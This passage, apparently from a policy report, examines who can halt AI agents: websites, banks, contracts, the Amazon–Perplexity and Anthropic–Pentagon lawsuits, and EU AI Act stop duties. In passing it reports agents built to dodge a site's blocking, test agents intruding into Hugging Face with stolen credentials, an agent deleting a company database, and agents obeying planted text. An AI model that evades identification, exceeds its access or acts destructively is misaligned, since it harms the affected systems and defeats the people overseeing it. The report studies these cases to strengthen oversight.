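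The objection applies more strongly to treating the veto as a transfer of responsibility. A shop could apply Green's test to its returns desk by slipping some plainly invalid refunds into the approval queue, with the payments disabled, and counting how many the clerks reject. If they catch one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the shop shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard or discipline a clerk for an invalid refund that got through. It would do better to ask for approval less often and show the purchase date when it does.

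## Refusal by websites, payment services and people affected

An agent that buys, books or pays must use someone else's system, and whoever runs that system can refuse. A website can block the agent's visit, a bank can decline its payment, and a service can revoke the key it uses. They can do this without help from the developer, the integrator or the user, and often without knowing who those parties are. But each refusal covers only one system. If the payment company turned down every request from the refund agent, the agent could still email customers promising them money.

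### What each outsider has to recognise

A payment company can decline a refund above an agreed limit without knowing that an agent asked for it. In the Saturday evening case, the company can also see that the purchase is three years old, which the clerk may not know, because a card refund normally refers back to the original payment. Even without having read the shop's returns policy, it could hold every refund on a purchase more than a year old until the shop confirms it.

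When a customer's own agent pays with the customer's card, the bank has the harder task of judging whether the customer wanted that particular purchase. Fraud checks look for breaks in a customer's habits, such as a new device or a burst of orders at three in the morning, and an agent the customer authorized can produce both. The bank can ask the customer to confirm, but a customer who is asleep while the agent shops won't answer. A mistaken order from the usual shop at the usual price will probably pass the checks.

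Before a service can refuse a key it issued because of harm, it has to connect the key with that harm. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, Railway received a valid token and an ordinary command. Nothing in the request showed that the account's owner hadn't intended the deletion.

Websites may have the least information for recognising an AI agent. An agent built into a browser uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person. Educated Guesswork explains that this lets users bring AI to a site whether or not the site wants it. A browser sends a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software making the request, but the software writes that line itself and can give another program's name. Without an accurate label, the site has to use clues such as the speed of the clicks to guess whether a visitor is an agent.

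### Identification that an outsider can check

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a fuller kind of label in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each ID would belong to one running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. An outsider could use it to find out whether the system had passed a safety certification, whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut the system down. A payment company can block the refund agent's requests by itself, but it needs that contact to get the agent shut down.

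*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, treats IDs as one of several shared systems that agents will need. Another would link an agent to a person or company accountable for its actions. The paper also discusses separate channels for agents' traffic, which a website could close during a malfunction and still keep serving its human customers. It also describes "rollbacks", which would let a service void an agent's actions.

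An ID is only useful if it is hard to forge. Usually, the agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks this digital signature using a matching published key. In October 2025, Visa announced such a scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from unknown bots.

If the refund agent signed its requests, the payment company could suspend it alone and let the shop's staff keep issuing refunds by hand. A signature wouldn't show that a refund was correct, because an agent that has misread a policy or obeyed an attacker's planted text still signs its requests properly. Using the same ID on every site would also let companies track the person behind the agent.

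The larger obstacle is that an agent's maker may not want websites to recognise the agent, because a site that can identify it to stop a malfunction can also block it for commercial reasons.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose built-in agent can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation, made in its complaint, that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to get round the barrier. In a letter of 31 October,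 *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer Kaba accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued a few days later.

Amazon argues that a customer's permission isn't enough, because the store belongs to Amazon. It compares shopping agents with food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that Comet gave customers a "significantly degraded" shopping experience. Perplexity replied that the agent visits a site "with your credentials, your permissions, and your rights", in a post quoted by Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*. On this view, a company has no more right to reject a customer's choice of AI than to reject the customer. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity called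 the legal threat bullying.

The delivery comparison is weaker than it looks, since Comet works on the customer's own computer and in their account, more like a friend using their login. How well the agent shops also seems to be the customer's concern, since the customer pays for the result. Amazon's argument about transparency is much stronger. A shop that can't tell an agent from a person can't apply different security checks to it or cut it off when it goes wrong. Perplexity's approach would deny every website that choice, including those with no commercial motive.

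Older cases had left the law unclear. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a court used trespass law to keep a price-comparison company's programs off eBay. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that collecting public profiles probably didn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon sued under that act and its Californian counterpart, but its accounts, unlike the LinkedIn profiles, require passwords.

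Amazon won at first, when District Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agent from customers' accounts on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the agent works. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity probably hadn't. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions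 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, in the latest ruling in the case. Judge Milan Smith had written in the August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

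The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests, because it concerns only a temporary ban under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence available so far. The result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers contact Amazon directly. An agent's maker could therefore risk breaking anti-hacking law when the maker of another agent that makes the same purchase for the same customer would not.

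The decision also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon did. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who had sent Muse to shop saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, yet it evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court.

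Relying on contracts moves the risk towards the customer, who accepted Amazon's terms, probably without reading them. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Goldman sees no easy answer, because websites need a right of refusal to fend off attacks but will claim a broader right than they need.

A possible compromise would require agents to identify themselves and let sites refuse them because of fraud, security or overload, but not to protect a site's own shopping assistant. Someone would then have to decide whether a site's stated security concern was genuine. Developers' customers face the same difficulty when they lose access to a model.

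### Hugging Face stopped agents it couldn't identify

An outsider can sometimes stop an agent that has no ID, if the agent's conduct is plainly unauthorised. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion by AI agents into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system connected the warning signs. The company then removed the intruders' foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When it published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

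They were OpenAI's and came from an internal test. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day and credited Hugging Face's security team and agents with stopping the activity there.

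Hugging Face could protect its own systems knowing only that nobody had authorised the activity. But it couldn't halt agents running on OpenAI's computers, and it didn't know whom to ask. An ID might have shortened those four days, though an agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to present an accurate one. OpenAI, which could halt the agents, later adopted its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity.

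### People affected by a system they don't use

A website can refuse an agent's request, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system usually had no chance to refuse its use. The employer deployed the system and its recruiters use it, while the applicant has no account and may not know the system exists.

The EU gives affected people several ways to contest a decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to the supervising authority. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, also protects people against important decisions that a machine makes alone. In many such cases, they can have a human review the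 decision, give their side and contest the result.

The privacy law comes closest to a veto because, by default, people needn't accept a significant decision made only by a machine. Exceptions include decisions made with explicit consent and those necessary for a contract. Even where the law applies fully, the applicant gets a human decision only on their own application, and the system continues to score everyone else's.

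There is a good argument for letting affected people trigger a review but leaving the decision to halt the system to someone who can see the whole pattern of its decisions. If a thousand people apply for one job, 999 will lose, and each would have a reason to halt the system until it produced a different answer. One halt would delay every other applicant, and in a system that pays benefits, it could leave people without money for rent. The person affected also sees only one case, and a rejection letter looks the same whether the software is biased or another candidate was better. Anyone may stop an escalator because the danger is visible and stopping it causes little disruption, but neither is usually true of a hiring system.

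However, the remedy comes late and corrects only one case at a time. An employer may have filled the job by the time it explains a rejection. If a fault wrongly rejects a thousand people, each needs a separate complaint to correct their case, and many will never suspect a fault.

In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, individual claimants won appeals, but the government kept using the system against hundreds of thousands of others. The system used automated arithmetic rather than AI, spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year to calculate whether they had received too much in benefits. People could ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. In 2017, tribunal members began to find that this averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal those decisions, which would have risked a binding ruling, and continued to issue debts calculated the same way. It didn't stop relying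 on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in court.

A deployer can reduce this problem by treating complaints as evidence about the system as well as about the person complaining. For example, an employer might commit to pausing automatic rejections whenever its reviewers overturn more than a fifth of those contested that week. Twenty applicants with good complaints in the same week might then stop the system, though none of them could do so alone.

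## Stop rights written into contracts

On the Saturday evening when the refund agent went wrong, the contract with the shop barred the integrator's engineer from cutting off the payments. A contract can set who may halt a program, how much warning they must give and who bears the cost if halting it was a mistake.

Most integrators accept a developer's standard terms online. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated June 2025, according to *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's Services Agreement dates from May 2025, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still refer to it.

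| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose breach can lead to a suspension? | The customer's or any user's | The customer's; if an end user is at fault, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user |
| Is there a warning? | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no deadline | Reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, unless OpenAI needs to act sooner |
| Must the suspension be narrow? | No, it can cover any part of the service or all of it | In a security emergency, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to keep it narrow |
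| When can the developer end the contract? | On 30 days' notice for any reason, or at once if the law forbids the service | If the customer doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days, or becomes insolvent or closes |
| What is the most it normally owes? | Twelve months' fees, and nothing for a suspension | Twelve months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

### Thirty days to fix a breach, but no service

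Both developers give a customer 30 days to fix a material breach before ending the contract over it. This "cure period" doesn't apply to suspensions, so a developer can cut off the refund agent immediately while leaving the contract in force.

Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to restore service once the integrator has fixed the problem. If the integrator thinks there was no problem, the terms call for up to 45 days of informal talks before arbitration. The integrator can ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime, but a small software firm may not be able to afford that.

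A developer needs to be able to suspend customers without a cure period, because it shouldn't have to give a fraudster 30 days to stop. Anthropic's clause also lets it suspend service for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as one of its own suppliers cutting it off. The refund agent might then stop because of a dispute between Anthropic and a company unknown to the shop. A statute can also require a developer to revoke a customer's licence, whatever notice the contract promises.

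The developer also has less drastic options. Anthropic's Usage Policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows the company to slow a customer's access or to block or change individual outputs. The contract doesn't require Anthropic to try these first.

Rights to information mostly favour the developer. Anthropic can require a customer to answer reasonable questions about its identity and use of the service. OpenAI will give a customer an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security, at most once a year, but that wouldn't help an integrator find out why it had lost access. Neither company's suspension clause requires the company to show its evidence, so an integrator may not know what to fix.

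In April 2026, a company with more than 60 accounts lost access to Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's only way to appeal was a Google form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation for the loss of access was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

### One clerk's breach, traced up the chain

Suppose a clerk uses the refund agent to write fraudulent emails to the shop's customers. The developer's usage policy forbids this, but the clerk has no contract with the developer. The integrator therefore has to repeat the developer's rules in its contract with the shop, in what lawyers call a flow-down clause, and the shop has to apply them to its staff.

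How much the integrator has to do depends on the contract's wording. Under Anthropic's current terms, users "may only use the Services in compliance" with its policies, and the customer is responsible for everything done under its account. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) required only that a customer make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its users complied. An integrator that had taken sensible precautions could meet that duty even if a user broke the policies.

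Once someone discovers the emails, several parties may act:

1. The shop can close the clerk's login.
2. The integrator can suspend the clerk or the whole shop, provided its contract with the shop says so. Without such a clause, it answers to the developer for conduct that it has no clear right to stop.
3. The developer can suspend the integrator. Anthropic can do this as soon as it reasonably believes that any user has broken the rules. OpenAI can ask the integrator to suspend the clerk, and can do so itself if the integrator doesn't act promptly.
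4. If the integrator buys the model through a cloud company, that company can suspend it too. On Amazon's Bedrock service, both AWS and Anthropic have this right, so the integrator might have to satisfy both of them before its service returns.

An integrator that did nothing wrong can therefore lose service because of one clerk's actions, and so can every other shop it supplies. Anthropic could suspend only part of the service, but it doesn't have to.

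OpenAI's approach is fairer to the integrator but doesn't fully protect it. OpenAI can suspend the whole service if the customer breaks the agreement, which says the customer won't "permit" end users to misuse the model. If the integrator had ignored earlier complaints about the clerk, OpenAI could argue that it had permitted the emails. An integrator's best protection is probably the ability to identify and suspend one user within minutes, before anyone further up the chain has a reason to suspend everyone.

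### Who pays for a wrongful stop

Suppose the integrator pays a developer £40,000 a year, and a mistaken three-day suspension costs it £150,000. Under Anthropic's terms, the integrator recovers nothing, because Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. OpenAI's suspension clause has no such exclusion, but the integrator would have to prove that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Even then, it couldn't normally claim lost profits or recover more than £40,000.

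If the developer fails to stop misuse, a customer who lost money to the clerk's emails could sue it for more than the cap, which the customer never agreed to. However, both developers require the integrator to cover such claims when a user has broken the rules, and the caps don't limit that duty. The integrator may therefore pay both when the developer blocks legitimate use and when it fails to stop misuse.

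These terms give a developer a financial reason to suspend early. It would owe almost nothing in damages for a mistaken suspension, but missing a fraud could lead to a lawsuit whose costs the integrator might be unable to cover. The main deterrent is the risk of losing customers. That may protect a large customer, but a developer would hardly notice losing one small integrator.

The caps create a different problem when the agent simply makes a mistake. Both developers leave customers to check whether the model's outputs suit their purpose. If the agent pays out £30,000 in wrong refunds, the developer will probably owe nothing, so the contract gives it little reason to build a stop for that kind of error. The shop and the integrator must split the loss.

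Their own contract would also have been the easiest place to prevent the Saturday evening problem. It could let any duty manager order a halt, require the integrator's engineer to carry it out within fifteen minutes, and excuse both sides from paying for an honest false alarm. It could also provide for continuity, for example by requiring the integrator to keep a second model ready or give three months' notice before withdrawing the product.

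### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Very large customers can negotiate with the developer. The Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's last restrictions on how it could use Claude, and the dispute went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a looser usage policy than the one for Anthropic's commercial customers. The policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which in practice means weapons that kill without human control.

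During talks on a new deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security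 and the second that national security depended on it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the military switched to another supplier. Amodei had already offered to help with such a switch.

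The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and that same day Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." In a memo dated two days earlier, which Hegseth had formally relied on, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

### A limit that Anthropic couldn't enforce

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could have interrupted a military operation, although Hegseth's accusation suggests it could. The restrictions were a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic couldn't enforce technically or check directly. The government version of Claude contained a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

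The Pentagon's copy of Claude didn't change after installation, and Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would have tested before using. Axios reported that Anthropic made the same points in April in its "no kill switch" filing to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

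At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer didn't dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude once it was on government systems, according to S&P Global. He also said the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way.

Anthropic thus had authority under the contract, but it lacked the means and knowledge to veto a use effectively. If an official had used Claude for forbidden surveillance, Claude might have done the work, and Anthropic might have learned of it months later from a contractor or a journalist. It could then have tried to end the contract or gone to court, but the surveillance would already have happened. An open-weight licence has the same weakness.

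A technical limit takes effect automatically, whereas a contractual stop right requires the developer to notice a breach and invoke a clause. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

The Pentagon objected strongly to a limit that nobody could enforce, partly because a contract can slow down a customer who intends to obey it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, a commander who respected the contract might have had to wait for the company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

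Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the technical evidence suggests that the company couldn't have stopped the software.

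### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon designated it under two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit could review one of the designations. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, and Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could move to other AI suppliers as long as it followed the usual rules. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system.

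The Pentagon carried on removing Claude regardless. A government lawyer said it intended to finish by 30 September, as Outlook Business reported.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even for good reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

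The majority also answered the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, Anthropic's power over the Pentagon came from the next version of Claude rather than the copy already installed.

That is a reasonable point about dependence, since a model that never changes soon falls behind, but it is less convincing as evidence of a danger during operations. The Pentagon tests each new version and can keep the old one if it dislikes the result. Tests might miss a well-hidden change in any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Anthropic differed from those competitors in refusing to sign. The majority itself said, when it rejected Anthropic's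 free-speech claim, that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" refers to deception, because it appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", and that a supplier openly enforcing its terms is not being deceptive. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking a designation.

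Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

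### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them should make military decisions because they answer to Congress, the courts and voters, while a company's executives don't. Private limits also create practical problems, since an officer might have to know the terms of every AI product used in an operation and guess what a phrase like "mass surveillance" covers. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that examining every possible use by every contractor would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

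Anthropic replied that it wasn't trying to make military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations and had based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail. Anthropic didn't consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. It feared, too, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

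Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to say that its product isn't safe for a particular job, although the Pentagon can run its own tests. The surveillance limit rests largely on a view of what the law should forbid. An AI company has no special authority on that question, but it doesn't need any to decline a sale.

The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may do so. But the argument is a much weaker reason to stop a military contractor from using Claude for its payroll, which Hegseth's February announcement appeared to do. The government's lawyer conceded in March that the announcement itself had no legal effect, but according to Anthropic's lawyer, more than 13 million people had read it by then.

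### What other suppliers may refuse

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The California court's record describes that agreement mainly through a leaked memo by Amodei. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the same customer, so the memo is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

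A working technical safety layer could still block a forbidden use without anyone having to report it, whereas Anthropic relied on a promise and couldn't see whether the Pentagon kept it. OpenAI might have more power to interrupt the military than Anthropic had, provided OpenAI controlled the layer. If the Pentagon controlled it, the layer would restrain careless officials but not a deliberate decision by the department.

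Hegseth's January order is the federal purchasing rule most relevant to suppliers' refusals. It covers only the Pentagon's AI contracts and concerns their terms, so a supplier could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that declines some lawful requests. Hegseth seems to want to prevent that too, since he has said the Pentagon won't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

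The D.C. Circuit's ruling puts more pressure on suppliers to accept the clause. A supplier that refused could already expect to lose a contract, and now it also risks a designation that keeps its product out of other contractors' military work. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the decision for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. A supplier that wants to keep a limit may therefore prefer to build it into the model, where the customer will find it during testing, rather than write it into a contract. But the majority's reasoning about training could apply to that supplier too.

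## Stop duties that law places on companies

A statute can require a way to stop an AI system even if a shop and an integrator leave it out of their contract. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. It puts most of the duties on the "provider", the company that places a system on the market under its own name. The provider must build in a way to halt the system, and must correct, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules. The deployer must suspend use if the system appears dangerous.

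These duties probably wouldn't cover the refund agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent with the rules that apply to them. A customer-service agent that processes refunds mainly faces transparency and privacy rules, unless it also feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. So even in the EU, the Saturday evening mistake could cost a shop a lot of money without anyone having a duty under the Act to stop it. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is a better test of the rules because it is high-risk.

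### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties do not yet apply to hiring agents. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, moving the start date for hiring and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates, replacing an earlier plan to tie the start to the Commission's view of readiness.

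A hiring agent already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Integrators may lose this exemption sooner than they expect, because they have to switch models when developers retire old ones. The amended article doesn't specify whether switching models counts as a significant change.

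### Building in a stop, suspending use and disabling the product

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override or reverse its output and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The amended Article 13 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the instructions for use to describe the measures.

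The stop must halt the system "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. A hiring agent could halt with forty rejection emails waiting to go out, or with half the applicants ranked by a faulty rule and the rest unranked. A sensible provider would define a safe state as one in which no message leaves and no application lapses while the agent is off. Perez points out that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which of its parts someone stopped and what they preserved. Perez found no law that deals with this.

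The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

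These articles partly provide for an effective veto. Article 14 provides the means to stop a system, Article 26 provides the authority, and the instructions for use provide some of the knowledge. But neither article sets a time limit for the stop, so a system could meet the wording even if stopping it took an hour.

The provider has the broadest duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its distributors and deployers. Harm alone doesn't trigger this duty. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities, but Article 20 doesn't require it to switch the system off in the meantime. A dangerous hiring agent will often also breach the Act, for instance its rules on accuracy, but the provider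 may need days to establish that.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident are also measured in days. Perez lists a maximum of fifteen days, ten if someone has died, and two for the most serious categories. The Act sets the order in which companies must notify one another, but not the order in which they should shut the system down, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

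### A hiring agent that rejects the wrong people

Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment firm uses a newly launched hiring agent. An integrator sells the agent under its own name and runs it on its own servers, using another company's model. After an update, the agent starts rejecting applicants with foreign degrees and emailing them the decision. One of the firm's recruiters notices the rejections.

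| Party | What it must do | What it can do | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment firm (deployer) | Suspend its own use and notify the integrator and the authority | Press the stop and cut the agent's access to email and calendars | Its duty ends with its own use, and it can't stop the agent at other employers |
| Integrator (provider) | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent if it breaches the Act | Halt the program for every customer | It can't repair the model, or halt any copy that a customer runs on its own servers |
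| Developer (provider of the model only) | Nothing under these three articles | Cut off the integrator's access to the model | It could stop new decisions everywhere but has no duty to, and probably doesn't know about the fault |

The Act works reasonably well here, because the recruiter knows about the problem and can stop the agent locally, while the integrator can stop it everywhere else. The main weakness is that the firm has arguably suspended use of the agent once the recruiter presses the stop button, even if the forty rejections still in the email service's queue go out five minutes later.

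The arrangement works less well if customers install the agent on their own servers. The integrator still has the duty to disable a faulty product, but it can only ask each customer to switch the agent off unless it has built in a remote shutdown, and some customers would object to a supplier having that power.

### How the provider role can move to another company

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

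Suppose the recruitment firm sets up a general office assistant to screen CVs instead of buying a hiring product. The developer sells and runs the assistant, but the firm becomes the provider because it has changed the assistant's purpose. The firm must now ensure that the system has a proper stop, and disable the system if it breaches the Act. Yet the firm doesn't have the assistant's code and may not be able to change how its stop button works. The developer could halt the assistant in moments but is no longer the provider. Perez concludes that the duty to act can move to the party less able to stop the system.

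One reason for the rule is that the developer didn't choose to use its assistant for hiring and may not know that anyone has. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that responsibility should follow control, and that a deployer controls who uses a system, for what tasks and with what human checks. That justifies making the deployer responsible for deciding when to stop, but it is a weaker justification for releasing the developer, which can shut the system off, from responsibility.

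The original provider must still help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specified that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for purposes such as testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway takes on the provider's duties without any right to that help.

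Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule and for refusing to cooperate with a new provider.

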